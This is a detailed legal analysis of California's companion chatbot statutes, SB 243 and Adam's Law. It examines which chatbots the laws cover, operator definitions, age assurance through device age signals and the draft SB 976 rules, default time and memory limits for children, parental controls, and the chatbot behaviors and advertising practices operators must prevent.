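The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets four tests for a companion chatbot. The product must be an AI system with a "natural language interface", which lets people type or speak to it in ordinary language. It must also give "adaptive, human-like responses". A bot that shows a menu of buttons and returns prewritten answers would probably fail both tests. It might not count as AI either, because the statute defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs.

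The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The statute does not define social needs, but gives "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" as one way to meet them, which might mean having a name, having a personality or talking about feelings. Finally, the system must be "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

It is debatable whether a chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship to meet the definition. The word "including" links this ability to social needs, and "including" usually introduces examples. But elsewhere in SB 243 the Legislature wrote "including, but not limited to" when it wanted an open list, and it did not do so here. Lawyers who have written about the definition generally treat the ability as necessary.

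The definition does not mention a product's marketing or intended use. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) contrasted this approach with the European Union's AI Act, which applies based on a system's intended purpose. In California, a company could sell a chatbot as a homework helper and still be an operator if the chatbot can also act as a friend and remember earlier conversations.

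General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can therefore fall under the companion chatbot law. ZwillGen thought the Legislature presumably wanted to cover most general-purpose language models. Eichen and Leong, writing for the same law firm in September 2026, said only that the definition was likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. An assistant that holds open-ended conversations and retains information about its users should meet all four tests, but a simple question-answering tool that doesn't retain such information might not.

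The capability test stops companies from avoiding the law by relabeling their products, but it is very broad. Almost any strong language model can act as a friend if a user asks, and that capability brings the whole product under the law. A child who uses a general assistant only for algebra gets the same default time limits as a child who confides in it.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that most of the 12 laws cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain relationships. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska go further and cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

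### The three exceptions

Section 22601 exempts three kinds of bot. One is a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's own operations, internal research, technical help, or productivity and analysis tasks based on source material. A general assistant does not qualify, because people also use it for many other things.

The word "only" could also cause trouble for ordinary businesses. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter (2025) imagined a hotel's virtual concierge that takes bookings, makes friendly conversation and asks returning guests about their earlier stays. Taking bookings is customer service, but the hotel also hopes guests will enjoy the conversation and keep it going. The three lawyers raised similar doubts about shopping assistants that remember customers' preferences, bank bots that help people manage stress,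 and "study buddy" bots that encourage students.

They advised companies to limit what their bots can do or to document that the bots' primary purpose is customer service. Limiting the bot seems safer, because a bot whose primary purpose is customer service may have other uses too. Still, a court might judge a bot's use by what the business offers it for. A store can't stop customers from confiding in its returns bot, so the exception would be nearly worthless if one such conversation could disqualify the bot.

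The Legislature passed a separate bill on customer service chatbots in 2026. Governor Newsom had not yet signed or vetoed it as of September 15, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

The video game exception covers only bots that are a feature of a game and give only replies related to that game. They must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on other topics. A character with scripted lines easily meets this standard, but one that runs on a language model may not, because players often find ways to steer such models off topic.

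The exception for voice assistants covers only a "stand-alone consumer electronic device", such as a smart speaker, so an assistant on a phone does not qualify. The device also must not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or produce output "likely to elicit emotional responses". Older speakers that set timers and play music should qualify, but a speaker that runs a modern conversational model with memory probably would not.

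A product outside all three exceptions is a companion chatbot only if it also passes the four tests. The table applies the tests and exceptions to eight kinds of product, along with two exclusions in Adam's Law for colleges and employers.

| Product | What matters most | Does Adam's Law apply? | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | It converses freely, and people use it for more than productivity | Yes | Clear if it remembers users; arguable if it has no memory |
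| Role-play app | Users return to the same human-like characters | Yes | Clear |
| Shopping or search assistant inside a social platform | Whether it keeps to products and search results, or chats freely and remembers users | Depends on the design | Arguable |
| Customer service bot | Whether customer service is its only use | Usually no | Clear for a bot that only handles orders and complaints; arguable for one like the hotel concierge |
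| Video game character | Whether it can talk about anything outside the game | No if it cannot; possibly if it can | Clear for scripted characters; arguable for those that run on a language model |
| Stand-alone voice assistant | Whether it sustains a relationship or tends to provoke emotion | No for simple devices | Clear for simple devices; arguable for newer conversational ones |
| University tutor | Whether the university offers it exclusively for educational settings | No, if so | Clear for the university; arguable for an outside company that supplies the tutor |
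| Employer's internal assistant | Whether the employer offers it exclusively to staff for work | No, if so | Clear |

The education exclusion covers only postsecondary institutions, so a high school that gives its students a chatbot tutor cannot rely on it. The law applies to public schools only if they count as a "person" who makes a chatbot available. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing an early version of the bill, argued that the term "operator" covered public entities as well as businesses. The later exclusion for colleges, many of which are public, gives that reading some support.

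The workplace exclusion applies to an entity "when making" a chatbot available exclusively to its employees, contractors or other personnel, so a company that runs both an internal assistant and a public companion app is still an operator of the app.

Neither exclusion appears in SB 243. If a university's AI tutor meets the definition of a companion chatbot, the university must still maintain SB 243's suicide protocol. But a 17-year-old freshman who uses the tutor gets none of the child protections in Adam's Law.

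### Who counts as an operator

Under Adam's Law, an operator is a person who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". That person can be a company or an individual, based anywhere. The definition sets no minimum user count or revenue, although the audit duty has a revenue threshold until 2032.

SB 243 instead refers to a person who makes a companion chatbot "platform" available. The two definitions usually cover the same company, but they could differ for role-play apps that let users design and share characters. SB 243 clearly applies to the company that runs the app. Under Adam's Law, someone could argue that the user who publishes a character is an operator too. Legislators probably did not intend this, since that user has no control over the app's age checks, time limits or parental controls.

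For most of its duties, Adam's Law also defines "operator" more narrowly, as one "who allows child users once age has been determined". A service for adults can therefore avoid most of the law by excluding children.

An operator may skip age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. Such an operator never determines anyone's age, so it could argue that the narrower wording doesn't cover it and that it owes no risk assessment or audit, though it would still have to give every user the protections. A court would probably reject this argument, because the operator does let children use its chatbot.

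### Services that exclude children

An operator that excludes children does not have to assess risks to them before a release, set default limits, provide parental controls or hire a child safety auditor. The rules on crisis response for children, advertising to them and the use of their data do not apply to it either.

Three parts of the law still apply. From January 1, 2027, the operator must carry out age assurance, so it cannot rely only on a ban on children in its terms of service. From July 1, 2027, it must publish a high-level description of how it complies with the age assurance rules and keep it accurate. Public prosecutors can seek civil penalties if it fails to do either.

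The enacted law does not exempt adults-only services. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had negotiated an exemption from the bill because it bars children from its service, but the enacted law contains no exemption for Anthropic. If Anthropic's assistant, Claude, meets the definition of a companion chatbot, the company must carry out age assurance and publish how it does so.

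Forlini may still be right that Anthropic won a concession in the negotiations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) gives "operator" only one meaning in its summary of the June 25 version of the bill. Legislators therefore probably added the narrower meaning in August. It relieves adults-only services of most of the compliance work.

These services must also still comply with SB 243, whose requirements include a suicide protocol, a notice about suitability for minors and annual reports. If a 15-year-old gets past the age check and comes to harm, the child would probably have no claim under Adam's Law, because its right to sue covers only duties that apply to operators that permit children. But the child might be able to sue under SB 243 if the service had no suicide protocol and its absence caused an injury.

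### Cases the law leaves unsettled

Many chatbot businesses do not train their own models. They pay a company such as OpenAI for access to one, then add a persona, an interface and perhaps a memory system. The business that offers the finished chatbot to the public is clearly an operator. The model's supplier probably is not an operator of that chatbot, because it does not itself offer the chatbot to users. VonCannon and colleagues wrote that consumers could sue "operators and developers" under SB 243, but that law places duties only on operators. Adam's Law also contains no separate duties for model suppliers.

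This could leave a small business responsible for a system that it cannot fully examine. The business must assess the risks to children before release, but the law does not require the supplier to share its test results, so the business would have to obtain them by contract or test the chatbot itself. If the supplier updates the model in a way that materially changes how the chatbot performs, the business may need to reassess the risks even though it changed nothing.

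Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model's files, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. If a teenager runs such a model at home, there may be no operator, since nobody else is making a chatbot available. The developer could argue that the files are not a chatbot until someone adds an interface, but that argument is weaker if the developer also supplies a chat program. A hobbyist who puts a companion chatbot on a public website fits the definition of an operator, however few people visit the site. If the hobbyist lets children use it, all the duties apply except the postponed audit, though prosecutors may have little interest in such a case.

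A court would be unlikely to accept that a chatbot stops being a companion chatbot when its operator turns off persistent conversational memory for children, as Adam's Law requires by default. The operator might argue that the chatbot can no longer sustain a relationship with a child, but the definition depends on what a system is "able" to do, and a parent can turn the memory back on. Accepting this argument would also defeat the purpose of the rule.

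It is less clear whether the law covers an assistant built without any memory. Eichen and Leong read the definition as requiring the ability to recall past interactions. ZwillGen had earlier suggested that the ability to hold a conversation over several turns might be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) called California's definition slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 law because only New York's mentions retaining a user's history.

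The wording of Adam's Law somewhat supports the stricter reading. It requires operators to repeat the AI notice "periodically during extended interactions", which suggests that an interaction is a whole conversation, not a single message and reply. A relationship across multiple interactions would then have to continue from one conversation to the next.

But a chatbot may not need persistent conversational memory to do that. The law's definition excludes information needed to identify a user or apply the user's preferences. For users aged 16 and 17, it also excludes stored conversations that they can choose to continue, as long as the operator does not use them to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old could therefore return to the same conversation with the same character every evening, even with memory, as the law defines it, turned off.

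## Checking every user's age or protecting everyone as a child

An operator that determines users' ages under section 21811, instead of protecting everyone as a child, must first use the age signal from the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043). If the signal does not establish a user's age, the operator must use the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media features.

### How the age signal works

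Newsom signed AB 1856 on the same day as Adam's Law. The bill rewrote much of the Digital Age Assurance Act. The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), requires the company behind a device's operating system to ask the account holder during setup for the primary user's birth date or age. The account holder must be an adult, either the user or the parent of a user under 18. The operating system then places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

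When a user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the user's age bracket from the operating system or the app store. The operating system may send only the minimum necessary information, so a chatbot company should learn that a user is between 13 and 15 but not the user's birthday. From then on, the developer counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age bracket.

The signal is the main evidence of a user's age, but a developer that has "clear and convincing information" of a different age must rely on that information instead. The Act gives the example of a parent who tells the developer the age of a child using a subaccount. It is less clear whether a guess based on the user's conversations, such as repeated mentions of ninth grade, would qualify.

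Nobody has to check the birth date. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* notes that the account holder only has to "indicate" an age, whereas Utah and Texas require app stores to verify it. If a 13-year-old sets up a phone alone and enters an adult's birth date, every app that requests an age signal will receive one for an adult. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable under the Act for the error.

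### Websites and older devices

Only apps receive the signal, so a company that offers its chatbot only through a website will not get it. An April 2026 version of AB 1856 would have extended the signal to websites. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described parallel duties for browser providers and website operators, but legislators had dropped the idea by mid-July, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

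When a company has both an app and a website, what it learns through the app also counts on the website. One clause of the Act covers a website where the user logs in from the device that sent the signal. Another covers a website where the user can create an account for the same service, and it does not mention the device. A child who uses one account on a phone and a laptop is probably covered on both, though this is open to some dispute because the two clauses overlap.

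AB 1856 also exempts open-source operating systems, which anyone may copy and modify, so a laptop running one may send no signal.

Alajaji (2026), in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, confirmed in late November that the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies have longer to deal with devices and apps already in use. For devices set up before January 1, the operating system provider has until July 1, 2027 to offer a way to enter the user's age. Developers that have not yet requested a signal for an app already on such a device have the same deadline to do so, if they have updated the app since the start of 2026.

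Many phones may therefore send no signal during the first half of 2027, when section 21811 will already be in force. Some older phones may never send one. The setup screen must require an age on a new device, but on an older device it only has to let the account holder enter one, so a family could ignore the request.

### The standard for users without a signal

SB 976 restricts personalized "addictive feeds" and notifications at certain hours. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) explains that a platform may offer them to a user only if it has actual knowledge that the user is not a minor, has reasonably determined this, or has a parent's consent. Adam's Law borrows the "reasonably determined" test from SB 976.

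Section 21811 requires the operator to rely on "the age determination" made under SB 976, but many chatbot companies have never had to make one because they run no social media feed. Eichen and Leong read the provision as adopting SB 976's standard for determining age, which seems to be the only reading that gives it much effect.

The SB 976 test also separates users only into adults and everyone else, but Adam's Law has different memory rules for users aged 16 and 17 and lets parents block access for those under 16. An operator that knows only that a user has not passed as an adult would be safest applying the rules for younger children.

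The Attorney General must write regulations defining a reasonable determination, and published a draft on May 15, 2026. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft accepts facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* describes the listed methods as examples, so companies can use others. Any method must be reasonably effective at identifying minors, perform consistently and produce measurable results, but the department does not mention a maximum error rate.

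The draft rejects several common shortcuts:

- a user's own statement of being an adult
- an age limit in the terms of service
- a payment method that minors can also use
- a face scan without reasonable measures against photos, recorded videos and altered images
- an inconclusive result from any method

The department rejected self-declaration because minors can easily lie about their age, and said studies it reviewed found such statements inaccurate. It rejected terms of service for a similar reason, noting that millions of children under 13 use services whose terms exclude them.

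But the age signal is also a kind of self-declaration. Under the draft, a platform that receives an adult signal does not have to check further unless it has clear and convincing information that the user is a minor. A child who enters a false birth date when setting up a phone therefore passes as an adult in every app, even though falsely clicking "I am over 18" on a website would gain them nothing. Treating the two differently makes some sense when parents set up the phone, but much less when children do it themselves.

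Companies could not make government identification the only option. They would also have to let users appeal a decision and explain the result in writing.

As far as the public record shows, these rules were not final at the start of December 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), the official page on the rulemaking, indicated in late November that staff were still reviewing public comments. If the department changes the draft, it must normally take comments on the new text for at least 15 days. The state's Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the final version, a period that would run into January even if it had started in late November. The statutory test still applies on January 1, so operators may have to decide what is reasonable with only a draft as guidance.

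### Three users

Suppose a father enters his 15-year-old's correct birth date when setting up the child's phone. When the child installs a chatbot app, the operator receives the signal for ages 13 to 15. If the child claims to be 19 when creating an account, the signal should still prevail, because an unsupported claim is hardly clear and convincing evidence. The operator must then either exclude the child or, from July 2027, apply the child protections.

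The operator may request the signal again periodically, but does not have to do so at every login. Periodic requests are useful because the child will eventually turn 16 and then 18.

Suppose the same child opens the chatbot in a web browser. If the child logs in to the account used on the phone, the operator still has actual knowledge of the child's age. But if the child creates a new account on a school laptop with a different email address, the operator has no signal and no way to link the two accounts. It must use another method, such as facial age estimation. If the result is inconclusive, the operator cannot treat the child as an adult.

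The third user is a 45-year-old who opens the chatbot in a browser and gives no age. If the operator checks ages, this user can probably pass a facial age estimate quickly. A 19-year-old might fail the same test and have to show identification or appeal. If an adult refuses every method, the operator has no reasonable determination of age, and section 21811 does not specify what happens next. The operator's safest course is to apply the child protections or refuse access.

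If the operator protects everyone instead, the 45-year-old does not have to prove anything but gets a child's version of the chatbot. From July 2027, the default settings for children will apply. A linked parent account can change them, but few 45-year-olds have one. The text that GovBuddy reprints keeps the settings in place "unless the operator has actual knowledge the user is not a child".

Adam's Law does not define actual knowledge. An adult age signal should be enough to establish it, and a valid identity document most likely would be too. A facial estimate is more doubtful, because SB 976 lists actual knowledge and a reasonable determination separately. The 45-year-old might therefore need stronger proof of age to change the default settings of an operator that protects everyone as a child than to pass an age check elsewhere.

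Even then, only the default settings can change. An operator that protects everyone as a child must apply the law's limits on advertising, data use and chatbot behavior to every user, including those it knows are adults. That might suit a homework helper but not an app that sells romantic role-play to adults, because the operator would have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in any user.

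An app developer that protects everyone as a child must still learn users' ages, because the Digital Age Assurance Act separately requires the developer to request an age signal. This option therefore saves the most trouble for chatbots that people reach only through a browser.

### How often age checks go wrong

In *Age Assurance Online*, Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) concluded that none of the main methods of checking age is sufficient alone. Facial estimation works for anyone with a camera, but it cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so a system that uses it to keep minors out must also turn away adults who do not look clearly older than 18. Government identification is accurate when its rightful owner uses it, but many people do not have any.

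Some companies predict a person's age from behavior, such as how they use a service. Rescorla and colleagues consider this better as a backup, because a company can't yet assess a new user's behavior. Adam's Law allows for this approach. An operator that admits children must publish its method for identifying users likely to be children and describe what it does when it identifies one.

Public tests of facial age estimation include an Australian government trial and evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. EFF (2025) cited both in comments on the planned SB 976 rules and argued that age assurance is inaccurate and racially biased. Error rates from such tests do not carry over directly to a chatbot, because they depend on the ages of the people tested and on how cautious the company makes its cutoff.

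The effect of a given error rate is easier to calculate. Suppose 100,000 children and 900,000 adults use a chatbot. The error rates in this table are assumed for illustration.

| Assumed approach | Adults treated as children | Children treated as adults | Adults as a share of those treated as children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient check: wrong for 1% of adults and 20% of children | 9,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
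| Balanced check: wrong for 5% of each group | 45,000 | 5,000 | 32% |
| Strict check: wrong for 10% of adults and 1% of children | 90,000 | 1,000 | 48% |
| No check, everyone protected | 900,000 | 0 | 90% |

The balanced check mistakes 5% of the 900,000 adults, or 45,000 people, for children, and 5% of the 100,000 children, or 5,000, for adults. Those 45,000 adults and the 95,000 correctly identified children all receive the child protections, so nearly a third of the 140,000 protected users are adults. Even a small error rate affects many adults because they outnumber children nine to one in this example.

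A facial check would mostly misjudge people close to 18, so it would inconvenience college students far more than retirees. Appeals would correct some of the mistakes, but would mean asking those users for more information.

The draft SB 976 rules push companies toward the stricter options in the table, because an inconclusive result cannot count as proof of adulthood. The rules would also require platforms to publish a figure for how well their methods identify minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Platforms would not have to publish how many adults their methods misclassify, and a company could score well on the published figure by treating almost everyone as a child. It is uncertain whether the publication requirement would apply to a chatbot operator that only borrows the SB 976 standard.

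The department estimated that age assurance would cost platforms with the largest user bases an average of $82,707 in the first year. That is trivial for a company such as OpenAI. A small developer would presumably have fewer users to check, but might still find it cheaper to give every user the protections meant for children.

None of these figures account for deliberate evasion. Rescorla and colleagues found that no system can keep out every minor without blocking large numbers of adults. A child can borrow an older friend's device or use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in a state without age checks. The researchers expect less evasion if a service gives minors safer settings instead of excluding them, as long as the settings do not spoil the experience. A one-hour limit and a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations may well spoil it for some teenagers.

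### Privacy and security objections

Senator Padilla's office calls the age signal "privacy protective", which is fair compared with most alternatives, because a chatbot company receives an age bracket instead of a passport scan. Reason Foundation's *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act* also credits the Act with reducing families' exposure to identity theft and their need to give sensitive information to online platforms.

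Every developer that receives the signal still learns which of its users are children, which is sensitive information. The Act bars developers from sharing the signal for purposes the Act does not require, and AB 1856 added a ban on requesting a signal unless the law requires it. A dishonest developer could ignore these legal limits.

EFF objects to the whole system. In its July 2026 statement, it acknowledged that the Act does not require anyone to verify ages, but predicted that the threat of fines would push operating system companies to do so anyway. It expects more identity checks and face scans, which would create more data for criminals to steal. EFF also considers the Act unconstitutional, although it withdrew its opposition to AB 1856 after the amendments on browsers and open-source software.

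The Act allows penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child for an intentional violation, but an operating system company that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for an incorrect signal. This weakens the prediction about fines, because a company that asks for a birth date and passes on the answer has little legal reason to demand a passport as well.

EFF's concern applies more strongly to people who use chatbots in a browser, where operators that check ages need more than a user's word. Rescorla and colleagues found that the most common systems make people identify themselves or submit an image of their face. A separate company often does the check and tells the service only whether the person is old enough. But that company learns who the person is and which service they want to use, and no technical barrier stops the two businesses from combining their records. Doing so could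 link a companion chatbot user's real name to conversations about illness, sex or suicide.

In safer designs, software on the device enforces the restrictions itself, or a zero-knowledge proof confirms that a person is old enough without disclosing who they are. Rescorla and colleagues consider these the most private options, though companies have not deployed them widely. California's signal keeps the birth date on the user's side, but the app still receives the age bracket, so the signal is less private than enforcement on the device.

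To limit the damage, the draft SB 976 rules would let a company collect only the data it needs for the age check, and would require it to store the data securely and delete it immediately afterwards. In comments filed with the state, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) praised the rules as protective of both privacy and speech. Prompt deletion reduces what a later breach could expose, but users cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted their data.

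SB 976 allows a company to use age-check data to comply with "another applicable law", but the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) found that the draft rules omit those words and permit use only for SB 976. Under a literal reading, a social media company that also runs a chatbot could not reuse that data to comply with Adam's Law and would have to collect the same sensitive information twice, unless the final rules restore the missing words.

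## Default limits, parental controls and forbidden chatbot behaviour

From July 1, 2027, an operator that lets children use its companion chatbot must set it up differently for them. Section 21812(d) limits how long a child can chat and what the chatbot can remember. It also lists 14 kinds of behavior the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent. Section 21813 restricts advertising to children and the use of their data.

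### One evening with a compliant chatbot

Suppose Rosa, who is 14, uses a companion chatbot on a school night in September 2027. The operator has received her age signal, and no parent has linked an account to hers.

Operators must turn off push notifications for children by default, so a chatbot can't send a child an alert asking where she has been. The law does not define push notifications, so an email might not count as one.

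When persistent conversational memory is off, a chatbot cannot bring up a fight with a friend that a child described on an earlier day. It can still answer in Spanish or explain algebra at a ninth-grade level if the child prefers, because preferences do not count as memory. The August 17 version of the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, would have stopped children from giving a chatbot standing instructions, including personal preferences. Legislators dropped that ban on August 28.

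Turning memory off stops the chatbot from using earlier conversations in later ones, but the enacted law still lets the operator keep records of them. Until August, the bill would have put children's chatbots in an "ephemeral mode", with the operator permanently deleting each conversation within 48 hours.

The operator must tell Rosa, in language suited to a child, that she is talking to an AI, and repeat the notice periodically during long chats. The law sets no interval, so one notice when she opens the app and another half an hour later would probably be enough. The operator must also provide usage reminders, such as a message that she has been chatting for 45 minutes, but it can choose their wording and timing.

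The enacted law applies the one-hour limit to a "continuous usage session". Earlier versions of the bill applied it to a "single conversation", so a child might have avoided the limit by starting a new one. The law sets no minimum break, however, so a child may be able to return after a few minutes.

If she chats again from 8:30 to 9:30, she reaches the two-hour daily limit. This limit covers all of the operator's companion chatbots together, so switching to another character or app from the same company won't give her more time. She would have a separate two hours on a different company's chatbot. Neither limit has an exception for a child in the middle of a distressing conversation, although the operator's crisis response protocol still applies.

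### What a parent can change

Only a parent can change these four default settings, through a linked parent account. The parent must be able to adjust each one separately. For example, Rosa's mother could allow three hours a day and leave memory off. If no parent links an account, the defaults stay in place.

"Parent" includes a legal guardian but excludes the parents of an emancipated (legally independent) minor. An emancipated 17-year-old therefore seems to have nobody who can change the settings until they turn 18.

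The AI notices and the rules on chatbot behavior are not default settings, so a parent cannot waive them.

Operators must also let parents block a child under 16 from the chatbot completely. They may offer the same option to parents of 16- and 17-year-olds but do not have to. Those parents could perhaps nearly block access by cutting the daily limit to a few minutes, since the law sets no range for adjustments. The controls do not have to let parents read their children's conversations.

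The law has no procedure for proving that the adult behind a linked account is the child's parent. Age checks should make it hard for a child to pose as their own parent with a second account, but an 18-year-old friend could pass the checks and pose as the parent.

Many parents may never link an account. Operators must therefore promote the controls actively, through reminders, updates and tutorials.

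### Memory at 16 and 17

On August 28, legislators added a memory rule that lets 16- and 17-year-olds continue stored conversations even when memory is off. Because this rule starts at 16, a reopened conversation probably counts as memory for a younger child. Rosa might be able to read Monday's chat but not continue it.

The rule also lets an operator turn memory on by default for this age group if the operator has effective guardrails to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. The law's two examples are preventing the chatbot from using memory to return to topics the operator has identified as especially risky for children, and using technical controls backed by research, such as a limit on the number of exchanges in a conversation. If a 17-year-old talks about skipping meals in May and college applications in June, a chatbot with the first guardrail could remember the application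 deadlines in July but would not return to the subject of meals.

The drafting is awkward because the general rule requires operators to disable memory by default for every child, so the special rule makes sense only as an exception.

### Homework and the time limits

The time limits apply whether a child is confiding in a virtual friend or writing an essay. For example, a 17-year-old might spend a Sunday working on a history paper with a general assistant that counts as a companion chatbot. The assistant must stop after an hour, and after two hours in total it is unavailable until Monday.

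In its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade association TechNet objected to fixed limits, partly because it saw them as inconsistent with the rest of the bill. The bill relied on each operator's risk assessment to fit safety measures to the product, but it also fixed the number of hours.

The legislators who wrote the bill do not seem to have answered this objection publicly. Going by the bill's text, it could be answered by pointing out that the limits are only defaults, which a parent can raise for a weekend or permanently.

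Adam Raine's history is another argument against exempting homework, because the operator would have had to notice when he stopped using the chatbot mainly for school. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, quotes a Guardian article reporting that he first used ChatGPT for help with homework, including geometry and chemistry. Within months he was asking it about loneliness and his lack of happiness.

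These replies are fairly strong for a 14-year-old with an attentive parent, but weaker for a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account and who may have nobody else to ask for help with schoolwork. Legislators relaxed the memory rule for older teenagers but not the time limits, and a higher limit at 16 would have met much of TechNet's objection. An operator could also offer a separate study tool outside the definition of a companion chatbot, because only time spent with companion chatbots counts toward the limits.

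### Behavior that operators must try to prevent

The table groups the 14 kinds of behavior by purpose.

| Concern | What the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent |
|---|---|
| Dangerous encouragement | Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or physical or severe emotional harm to others |
| Medical care | Trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless the chatbot is designed for this and regulated as a medical device |
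| Sexual and romantic content | Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child; depicting the child or anyone else in such material; expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child |
| Sentience or a special bond | Claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion; claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship |
| Emotional reliance and flattery | Encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support; excessive praise; discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often |
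| Isolation from adults | Discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult; encouraging or instructing the child to get around parental controls or hide usage |
| Selling | Seeking gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship; advertising that breaks section 21813 |

Before August, the bill required "measures that prevent" the listed behavior, which suggested the measures had to succeed. The August 17 version changed this to "reasonable measures" and gave examples, including model training and standing instructions to the model. Legislators removed the examples on August 28, leaving operators to choose the measures.

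A chatbot may give a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe situations. It may recommend a product when the child explicitly asks for a recommendation. It may also provide ordinary sex education, because material with serious scientific value is not obscene. It can help write a love story about two fictional characters, since the romance rule covers only romantic interest in the child. The rule covers simulated interest too, so an operator could not defend a virtual boyfriend as fiction.

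The rule about special bonds became narrower at the end of August. It had covered any claim of a special relationship with the child, but the enacted version covers only claims to understand the child because of such a relationship. A chatbot therefore seems to be allowed to say "You're my best friend", but it may not say "I understand you better than anyone because of what we share".

### How the difficult phrases might apply

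No court has interpreted these phrases yet. The replies in this table are invented, and show where the lines probably fall.

| Situation | Probably acceptable | Probably over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Praise: a child shares a poem | "The second verse is vivid. The ending feels rushed." | "You're a genius. Nobody your age has ever written anything this good." |
| Emotional support: a child has had a bad day | "That sounds hard. Do you want to talk about it? Your aunt might be a good person to tell, too." | "Come to me first whenever you feel like this. I'm all the support you need." |
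| Emotion: a child says goodnight | "Good night, and good luck with the test." | "I feel so lonely when you leave." |
| Diagnosis: a child is always tired | "Regular sleep helps many people. If it goes on, see a doctor." | "You have depression. Follow this treatment plan for six weeks." |
| Breaks: a child has finished some algebra | "Do you want another problem, or is that enough for today?" | "Don't stop now. You need to check in with me every few hours." |

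The law forbids praise that is "disproportionate to the context". For example, "That's a remarkable achievement" is appropriate for a child who has won a state championship but excessive for one who has spelled a word correctly.

The phrase about emotional support is harder to apply. A chatbot may comfort a child, but it must not encourage the child to rely on it for comfort. "I'm here whenever you need to talk" could be read as either. Legislators made the phrase slightly stricter on August 28 by changing "continued reliance" to "reliance", so a single invitation might be enough to break the rule. A cautious operator could respond by making its chatbot brisk with unhappy children, which may not make them safer.

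The rule against claiming to be "capable of emotion" raises a similar problem for everyday politeness. "I'm glad that helped" literally claims an emotion, though a court would probably treat it as a figure of speech. It is less clear how a court would treat "I'll miss you", which also expresses emotional attachment to the child. Legislators removed such expressions of attachment from the list of forbidden behaviour.

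The California Chamber of Commerce argued that an early version of the bill did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary helpfulness. It said general wellness suggestions might count as treatment, and keeping a conversation going might count as discouraging a break. The enacted law keeps the rules on treatment and breaks almost unchanged. Advice to sleep more seems safe, but a breathing exercise for panic attacks is less clearly allowed, because a therapist might prescribe the same exercise as treatment.

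### How the list replaced "excessively sycophantic"

Until August 17, the bill prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses rather than excessive praise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the two-part definition in its July analysis. A response was sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. A sycophantic response was excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The second part came from the definition of "dark patterns", or manipulative design, in the state's consumer privacy law.

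Calling the child with the poem a genius would have met that definition only if the flattery mainly served to keep the child chatting and was likely to weaken the child's ability to make choices. Someone would have had to show both, and a single reply is rarely enough evidence of either.

The enacted wording makes the rule much easier to test because an evaluator can compare the praise with the child's work and judge whether they match, without having to prove purpose or effect.

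But the new rule covers only praise and flattery, whereas sycophancy also includes agreeing with whatever a user believes. Suppose Rosa writes that her friends all secretly hate her, and the chatbot replies that she is right and should drop them. The old definition might have covered this reply if it served to keep her engaged, but it contains no praise, and nothing else on the enacted list clearly covers it. Senator Padilla's office describes the law as covering manipulative outputs that "promote isolation from friends and family". On this point, the list protects only a child's willingness to take health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult. An operator might still have to address such replies if its risk assessment identifies them as a danger.

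### Advertising and children's data

Section 21813 prohibits operators from showing a child cross-context behavioral advertising, which is based on a person's activity on other companies' websites and apps. It also prohibits them from targeting advertising to a child using personal information from the child's conversations with the chatbot.

The second ban has a large exception for contextual advertising, which relates to what the child is doing at the time. The operator may choose an age-appropriate advertisement using the child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session. It must label the advertisement clearly and cannot use this information to build a profile of the child.

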